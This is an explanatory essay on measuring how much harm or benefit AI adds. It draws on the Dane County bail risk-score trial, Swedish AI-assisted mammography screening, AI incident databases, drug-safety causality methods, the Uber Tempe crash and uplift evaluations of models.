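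Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The physicians in these experiments mostly read written cases or looked at images, and could not examine the patient or order another test. In practice, examinations and further tests would help physicians catch errors, but they would also have more patients to see and less reason to suspect planted mistakes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong. The notes would also have been similar if physicians had ignored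 all of the chatbot's suggestions, good and bad.

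## Does adding AI produce more bad outcomes or fewer?

To find out whether an AI does more harm than good, we have to count the errors it prevents as well as the ones it causes. The most direct way to do this is to compare all outcomes with the AI to all outcomes without it.

### Human alone, AI alone and human with AI

A hospital could leave its scans to doctors, to an AI, or to doctors who see the AI's advice. In the invented example, doctors alone miss 150 of the 1,000 cancers and doctors with the AI miss 110. The AI alone would miss the 100 it wrongly clears. Each pair of these figures answers a different question:

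| Comparison | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | Should doctors see the AI's advice? | 40 fewer misses with the advice |
| AI alone against human alone | Should the AI replace the doctors? | 50 fewer misses with the AI alone |
| Human with AI against AI alone | Should a doctor check the AI? | 10 more misses with the doctors |

The first row gives the AI's marginal contribution compared with having no AI, and the last row gives the doctors' marginal contribution compared with using the AI alone. Doctors find 40 of the 100 cancers that the AI wrongly clears, but they miss 50 of the 900 that it flags, so they add 10 misses overall. The example leaves out the AI's false alarms. Doctors may prevent many unnecessary biopsies by rejecting these, so the extra misses don't show that the hospital should do without doctors.

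Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*, the AI alone did better on decision-making tasks, while combinations did best on creative tasks such as generating text and images.

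Those experiments used older systems, so the averages may not hold for current models. A better AI gives better advice, but it is also harder for a human and AI together to outperform. Where the law requires a human to decide, the hospital or court mainly needs to know whether people do better with the AI's advice than without it.

### When the decision hides the answer

In the invented example, we know that every patient has cancer, but in many real cases the decision affects what we can find out later. If a judge releases a defendant without bail, we can see whether the defendant commits a new crime. If the judge imposes cash bail, we never learn what the defendant would have done without it, so we can't tell whether the bail was necessary.

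Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. We can't solve it by assuming that defendants with bail would have behaved like similar defendants without it. The judge may have imposed bail for reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a defendant's lack of remorse.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how an experiment can get around part of the problem. A computer produces a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in randomly chosen cases. The method assumes that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, the judge told a defendant about a high risk score and this changed the defendant's behavior. The method also assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another.

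The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and imposing bail on someone who would not have committed one. We can count the first kind but not the second. However, because chance formed the two groups, the share of defendants who would commit no crime if released should be about the same in both. The judge either releases each of these defendants or gives them unnecessary bail. If the judge correctly releases one more defendant in every 100 after seeing the recommendations, one fewer in every 100 must have received unnecessary bail:

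Change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

We therefore know how much the recommendation changed the total error rate, even though we don't know the total error rate in either group.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first court appearance, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gave points for the defendant's age, charges and criminal record, and a separate set of rules, which took account of the county's policies and resources, turned the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI system, and Imai (2025), one of the researchers, said in a talk on the trial that it "is not an AI".

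The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. So when the judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it, the judge would usually have made the same decision without it.

The share of defendants given cash bail was almost the same whether judges saw the PSA's recommendation (25.6%) or not (25.2%), but the recommendation changed which defendants got it. When judges saw the recommendation, the share given cash bail rose from 43% to 52% among defendants for whom the PSA recommended it, and fell from 15% to 11% among the others.

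The counts in Imai's talk illustrate the method, but they include slightly more new crimes than those in the published paper, so the results are approximate.

| Share of all defendants | Judge doesn't see the PSA | Judge sees the PSA | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (error) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
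| Cash bail, would have committed a new crime without it (correct) | Unknown | Unknown | +1.1 |
| Cash bail, would not have committed one (error) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |

The two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 percentage points, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues' own estimates, which adjust for differences between defendants and which they call relatively precise, also show no statistically significant change. Still, the simple interval includes a drop of five wrong decisions per 100 defendants, which a county would surely care about. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it doesn't show that the PSA had no effect.

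The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the PSA scored every case, so the researchers could compare it with the judge where the two disagreed. If the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, we can see whether that person committed a new crime, but if the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, we don't know what the person would have done with a signature bond. Only 9.4% of the judge's unaided decisions were of this second type, so the researchers could still calculate a useful range for the difference in errors between the PSA and the judge.

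Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, with no significant difference in releases followed by a new crime. Whether the PSA did worse overall therefore depends on how bad we think each error is. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. In a longer version of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put that threshold at 0.35 when the new crime is violent. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

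The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, but the judge imposed it on only about 25%. The county could have made the PSA more lenient by moving the cut-off for cash bail, so the PSA's poor result may partly reflect where the cut-off was set and not just how well it predicts.

The researchers also gave 12 facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. Current models are far more capable, but with the same 12 facts they would still lack information the judge had, such as what the defense lawyer said about the defendant's family and job.

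### Fewer wrong decisions may not mean fewer crimes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final results. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, which is not a significant difference. In the interim counts, new crimes had been slightly less common with the PSA. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

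Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well, and bail seldom changed what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave without bail but not with it.

The second reason affects how to interpret the error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime without it, even if the defendant would also have committed one with it. They acknowledge this limitation. An AI could therefore make the judge much more accurate by this measure while preventing hardly any crimes. It might still do some good by sparing people unnecessary bail.

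The PSA may also have affected outcomes in ways other than through the bail decision. Griffin and colleagues note that the prosecution and defense lawyers saw the PSA whenever the judge did. The method still works if a lawyer's argument changed the judge's mind. But a lawyer might also have warned a client about a high score, and the PSA system recommended a level of supervision. Either could affect a defendant's behavior even if the choice between cash bail and a signature bond stayed the same.

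### Other evidence on judges

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on algorithms that predict crime or missed court dates, and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. One meta-analysis it cites pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

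The most optimistic figures come from comparing the algorithm alone with the judge alone. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whom the review discusses, dealt with selective labels by using the random assignment of defendants to stricter or more lenient judges. In their simulations, following an algorithm's recommendations could reduce crime, mostly measured as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But the simulations didn't test what would happen if judges saw the recommendations and could ignore them. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants predicted better with algorithmic advice than without it, but still significantly worse than the algorithm.

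Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges' frequent departures from the advice should ease fears of automation bias. They report that judges in the Dane County trial followed the recommendations they saw 70% of the time, but the correct figure is 75.5%. The 70% is how often judges' decisions agreed with recommendations they hadn't seen. Frequent departures are weak evidence against automation bias, because a judge can reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the PSA helped the judge depart from it in the right cases.

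### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence for AI is much better in breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier analysis of 80,033 participants, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

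Besides advising radiologists, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The trial therefore compared this whole procedure with one in which two radiologists read every scan. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI's advice and how much from the way it divided up the work, but a screening program can choose between the two procedures without that information.

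Selective labels are a problem here too, but in screening the outcome is harder to observe after the lenient decision. If radiologists call a woman back, further tests can show whether she has cancer, but if they clear her, a missed cancer may not be found for months or years. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the trial provides strong evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening, but weaker evidence that it reduces interval cancers.

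Finding more cancers also helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit.

A more accurate AI would not necessarily improve these results, because it may only get better at recognizing cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a screening system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists did not find at screening, the share was essentially unchanged (44.5% and 45.0%).

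The effect of adding AI also depends on how a hospital uses it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Because the radiologists don't see the AI's result, a wrong all-clear can't lead them to drop a correct finding, although they might become less careful if they know that an AI will check the scan too. This approach also adds scans to discuss and may produce more false alarms.

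Two differences could explain why AI helped in Sweden but not measurably in Dane County. A mammogram contains far more information than a short list of facts about a defendant, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning tends to help most with such rich data. The screening decision also matters more to the outcome, because finding a cancer usually leads to treatment, while bail seems to change the behavior of only about one defendant in 20.

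### Why an average doesn't settle one person's claim

A screening program has to choose a procedure before it knows which patients the procedure will help or harm, so it should base the choice on the average effect, once it has decided how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. If the AI prevents more misses than it causes, and nothing else changes, fewer patients will have a missed cancer. A program would need to know more than the average effect only if it gives extra weight to the misses an AI causes.

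The average also has to come from a similar setting. Dane County did not wait for its own results. It planned to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before the final summary came out.

A claim about one person's outcome depends on what would have happened to that person without the AI. Suppose a Swedish screening program adopts the new procedure, the AI gives a woman's scan a low score, and the only radiologist who reads it misses her cancer. Under the old procedure, a second radiologist would also have read the scan and might have found the cancer. We can't tell from the trial's average result whether that radiologist would have found it.

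The bail trial raises the same problem. When the PSA recommended cash bail, showing judges the recommendation raised the share of defendants who got it from 43% to 52%. For a defendant who got cash bail after the judge saw that recommendation, the probability of necessity is therefore between 16% and 100%, leaving aside sampling error. So the PSA probably caused some people to get cash bail, even though the total hardly changed. A defendant who spent weeks in jail because they couldn't pay might be one of them. Proving that the PSA caused their cash bail would help that defendant, but it would not show that the county should stop using the PSA, which also spared other people cash bail.

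## What can incident databases show about cause?

Most uses of AI have never been tested in a trial like those in Dane County and Sweden, so the public evidence about them is mostly individual cases in which something went wrong. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) and the AIAAIC Repository collect such cases. These cases are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but poor evidence of how much harm AI adds, because they leave out most of the harm that AI prevents and all of the harm that people cause without it.

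### What "implicated" means

AIID accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), this means the system must have played an important role in the chain of events, but need not be the only or main cause. Editors apply a version of the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI. They also check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a real or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence.

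The words "in substantially the same way" make this standard easier to meet than the legal test. Suppose a scammer clones a voice with AI, but would otherwise have hired an impersonator and stolen the same money. The AI made no difference to the loss but changed how it happened, so an editor could reasonably accept the case. Editors also work from public documents, mostly news articles, which often don't include enough information to establish what would have happened without the AI. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to read an entry as a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

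An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule keeps trivial malfunctions out of the database, but it also leaves out many cases in which an AI's safeguards worked.

The OECD requires a looser connection between the AI and the harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Language models sort news events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. They then sort each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD doesn't independently verify what the articles report.

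AIAAIC's repository is broader still. It is described as covering incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation, and an event can relate to AI even if the AI made no difference to it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) deliberately classifies harms instead of causes, and marks each harm as actual or potential. "Actual" therefore means that the harm occurred, but doesn't indicate what would have happened without the AI.

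### What the entries leave out

An entry in the AI Incident Database gives a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors can add classifications, including one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that requires a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that editors fill in these optional fields inconsistently and that most entries have only the basic ones.

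The basic fields have no set place for the AI's exact output, what the person thought before seeing it, or whether they followed it. In the invented example, doctors miss 60 of the cancers that the AI wrongly clears. A news story about one of these patients might report that the AI cleared her scan and the doctor missed her cancer. That would be true whether the doctor saw the tumour and then deferred to the AI, or never saw it and would have missed it without the AI.

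Counting cases makes the problem worse. Suppose newspapers reported every miss that followed a wrong all-clear, and AIID accepted them all. A hospital using the AI would have 60 incidents and 110 missed cancers, while a hospital with the same patients and no AI would have no incidents and 150 missed cancers. The 70 or more patients whose cancers the AI helped doctors find would not appear in the database, since nothing happened to them that a newspaper would report.

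### How a case reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases got through each step, only one in 64 would reach the database.

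The AI's role is especially hard to recognize in joint decisions. If a patient's cancer is missed and nobody tells her that an AI read her scan, the miss will look like an ordinary medical error. But a fatal crash involving a self-driving car will attract reporters and probably a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues also expect databases to miss slow and widely spread harms, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

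AIID depends on what its contributors happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. A rise in its numbers could therefore reflect more harm, more AI use, more press interest or a few more enthusiastic contributors.

Counting reports rather than incidents can also count the same event more than once. AIID editors link reports about the same event by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. In one incident, a machine punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One report's headline gives 54 workers treated and one in critical condition, while another gives 24 sent to hospital, so anyone counting victims would have to choose between the figures.

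The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death can therefore look like another death. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

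Incident databases can also undercount the harm AI causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many. If a hospital's AI led to 30 extra missed cancers, one article about the scandal could produce a single entry for all of them.

### Harm compared with use

Mengesha and colleagues try to make better use of incident databases by estimating exposure as well as harm. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred. They define the people at risk, the exposure, the harm and the period, then compare two periods.

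Their main example is conversations in which American users seek support about suicide or self-harm. They count a harm when the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They take the estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and multiply it by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. They then multiply by the share of undesired replies, also based on OpenAI's figures, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

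| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

This is a useful correction to raw counts, because the total can rise while each conversation becomes safer. But the last row isn't independent evidence of improvement. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm estimate by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure just returns that share. OpenAI measured the share on "challenging" conversations, where its models probably do worse than usual, so the harm estimate may be too high. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough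 uncertainty in all four estimates, the probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen was only about 59%.

Incident databases can be used to set a lower bound on harm, on the grounds that the true amount can't be less than what people have already recorded. Even this bound needs care. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 12 matching entries for 2025, but a language model assessed them as containing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two general stories, one about an OpenAI statistic and one about harmful chatbot characters. Entries are also allegations that may be wrong.

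A bigger problem is that a lower bound on harm involving AI can exceed the harm AI adds. In the invented example, a database could correctly record the 60 misses that follow wrong all-clears, even though the AI reduces misses overall. Exposure data alone doesn't solve this, because we also need the rate of harm among comparable people without the AI, as we do to calculate an excess fraction.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this in another example. Companies reported 537 crashes of automated vehicles in the US in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. To know whether the vehicles made roads safer, we would have to subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

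### 1,331 cases involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what goes wrong when AI harms children. They collected 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They assigned each incident one primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. If a report described several failures, they chose the one closest to the harm.

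| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and institutions deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements. On a random sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58, on a similar scale, for whether a case involved a plausible worst-case harm that the reports could not confirm. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their failure-mode results as provisional. The broad split in the table may be more reliable than 0.67 suggests, because the coders had particular trouble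 telling violations of social norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use, and neither confusion moves a case to a different row.

Jiao and colleagues avoid causal claims and report only which harms and failures occur together. They nevertheless conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal". Their coding can't establish this, because they assign each case only one failure even if several were but-for causes. For example, a school's AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a reliability failure of the AI, but they also describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity to the response to it. Another coder could easily have put the case in the first row.

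Choosing the most proximal failure also favours whatever happened last. Under that rule, a coder could attribute all 60 missed cancers to doctors' over-reliance and none to the AI's wrong all-clears. The 15% in the table therefore isn't the share of harm that better models would prevent.

### How drug regulators judge a single case

Drug regulators have dealt with similar reports for decades. Doctors report that a patient took a drug and became ill, and an assessor judges whether the drug was responsible. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use six categories: certain, probable, possible and unlikely, plus two for cases with too little usable information. "Possible" covers cases that another drug or disease could also explain. An assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether there is another explanation for the illness, and whether the patient improved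 after stopping the drug. The evidence that the drug was responsible is stronger if the illness returned when the patient took the drug again.

The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, turns similar considerations into ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

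We can try this on a patient whose cancer the doctor missed after the AI cleared her scan. Earlier studies show that wrong all-clears can mislead doctors (1 point), the miss came after the all-clear (2 points), and a later scan confirmed the cancer (1 point). But the doctor might have missed it anyway, which subtracts a point. The other questions don't apply or have no answer, so the total is 3, which rates as "possible". Without more information, all 60 patients would get the same score, including those whose cancers a doctor alone would have missed.

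Many drug reactions are reversible, so assessors can see what happens when the patient stops taking the drug. That comparison isn't possible for a missed cancer. The method might work better for a chatbot user whose delusions fade after a break and return with renewed use, though nobody should restart use deliberately to test this.

### When one product has unusually many reports

Regulators also look for patterns across reports using disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. Suppose 20 of a database's 200 reports about one chatbot involve self-harm, as do 20 of its 1,000 reports about other AI systems. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5.

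Calculating this ratio doesn't require exposure data, which makes it attractive for AI databases, but it isn't a relative risk. If the developer fixed unrelated faults in the chatbot and this eliminated 100 reports of other problems, self-harm would make up 20% of the remaining reports. The ratio would rise to 10 even though the chatbot had become safer and the number of self-harm cases had not changed. A well-publicized lawsuit could also raise the ratio by prompting more people to report. Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cause.

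US crash reports for driver assistance have a related weakness, because they show only that the system was in use shortly before the crash. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before it, but the reports also include crashes in which another driver ran into the car.

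When NHTSA first published driver-assistance crash reports in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. This did not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and they could transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often depended on customers to tell them about crashes. The reports also didn't include the miles driven with each system.

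### What investigators found in Tempe

A full investigation can establish far more than an incident report. The NTSB's 2019 report on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, reconstructs the last few seconds before the impact. The car's sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking down at a phone.

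From this timeline, investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17. So both the driver's inattention and the disabled braking may well have been but-for causes.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not assign percentages to any of these. The NTSB included the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian in its findings but not in its statement of probable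 cause.

This fits the NTSB's purpose of preventing other accidents. Uber could correct each of its failures without knowing whether that failure contributed 20% or 40%. But the difference between "probable cause" and "contributing factor" doesn't measure causal contribution either, and readers may wrongly conclude that the driver's part was larger than everyone else's combined.

### What an AI incident report should include

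The Tempe investigation and the missing details in the cancer case suggest what a useful report would record:

| Information | Why it matters | What it would be for a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software version and settings | Engineers can run the system again | The version that read the scan and its threshold for flagging |
| Log of inputs, outputs and times | It shows what the AI did and when | The image and the AI's score |
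| Advice as the person saw it | A hidden score can't have persuaded anyone | "Clear", with or without a warning |
| The person's first judgement | It separates a changed mind from an independent error | "Suspicious", before the doctor saw the all-clear |
| Ability to override, and the time available | It shows whether the person could have changed the result | The doctor could order another test but had 30 seconds per scan |
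| What the person did next | It shows whether they followed the advice | The doctor sent the patient home |
| Likely course without the AI | It answers the but-for question for a stated baseline | 18 of 20 other doctors found the tumour unaided |

The last item is a judgement, so the report should give the reasons for it and allow "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise people will guess, and their guesses will be counted in the database's statistics. The other items are facts that someone can save at the time, and some may be impossible to recover later.

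Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a template for reports. They recommend that organizations keep technical information, such as user interactions and changes in an agent's permissions, and records of safeguards, oversight and approvals. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so logs can't replace accounts from users. The field has not settled on a common format. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) included common data fields among the topics of a talk at a US government workshop in May.

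*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as malicious instructions on a web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, such records could show whether the agent had noticed that the 614 folders were pointers, and whether its deletion tool gave any warning. The framework helps investigators find causes, but because the three types can overlap, it doesn't divide the harm among them.

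Keeping all this information creates privacy risks. A scan is a medical record, and a long conversation with a chatbot may contain things the user has told nobody else. Removing names may not be enough, because the remaining details can sometimes identify a person. Sidhu and colleagues also note that a company deploying a model may be unable to monitor everything users give it.

Detailed records can also become evidence in lawsuits. A doctor who records "suspicious" and then sends the patient home has documented a mistake that would otherwise be hard to prove. Some doctors might respond by marking every doubtful scan as suspicious, which would make the record useless for measuring over-reliance. A developer may likewise prefer not to keep logs that could show a defect. But missing records can also hurt an innocent developer or doctor, who may be unable to show that the harm would have happened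 anyway.

Aviation offers a partial solution. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, although investigators' factual findings can still become evidence. NASA runs a confidential system where pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from penalties. AI companies and hospitals could similarly publish a short description of an incident and give the full record only to an independent investigator. Injured people should still be able to obtain the underlying logs through a court. Otherwise, a rule meant to encourage honesty would protect companies from claims by their own customers.

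Even perfect incident reports would describe only cases that ended badly. A hospital could record the same information for a random sample of all its scans, including those where the doctor found the cancer. That would show how often doctors change a correct judgement after a wrong all-clear from the AI, and how often an AI flag leads them to a tumour they had missed. Sampling would also take less work than recording a first judgement for every scan, and would expose fewer patients' records.

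## How do evaluations measure what a model adds to harm?

Incident databases record harm only after it has happened, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate beforehand. The developer can test what the model can produce, or run an experiment to see what people do with it. Only an experiment that also includes people without the model can show how much the model adds.

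### Testing a model and testing the people who use it

Most evaluations measure only a model's output. In OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), for example, AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Some tests also give experts the same questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialties. But even this result doesn't show that a person would do better with the model than with a search engine.

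Researchers find that out with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how the two groups do. In the invented example, such a trial would compare the misses of doctors with and without the AI, while a test of the AI's output would count only its 100 wrong all-clears. We can't calculate either result from the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, describes uplift studies as increasingly important because models are approaching the top scores on many ordinary tests.

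The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had help from an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, instructions reached an expert standard in all four domains, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons.

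The word "uplift" can cause confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organizations use it for any improvement in human performance, while others use it only for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model. Under that last definition, a company could report "no uplift" over its previous model even if both models help people a great deal.

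### The marginal-risk argument

Much of the current thinking about baselines comes from a debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that we should judge the risk of releasing such a model by how much it adds to the risk from existing technology. If a criminal could find instructions on the web, we learn little about the harm a model would add by showing that it can produce them too.

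*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the six steps Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds. An evaluator specifies the threat, then considers how serious it already is and what defenses exist. Next, the evaluator presents evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that the research of the time was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk.

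More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. It adds that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm will follow, because people can later fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

The baseline also rises over time. If ten successive models each raise people's success rate by 10% over the previous model, together they multiply it by about 2.6. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one would miss this increase because each step is small. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline as well, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem.

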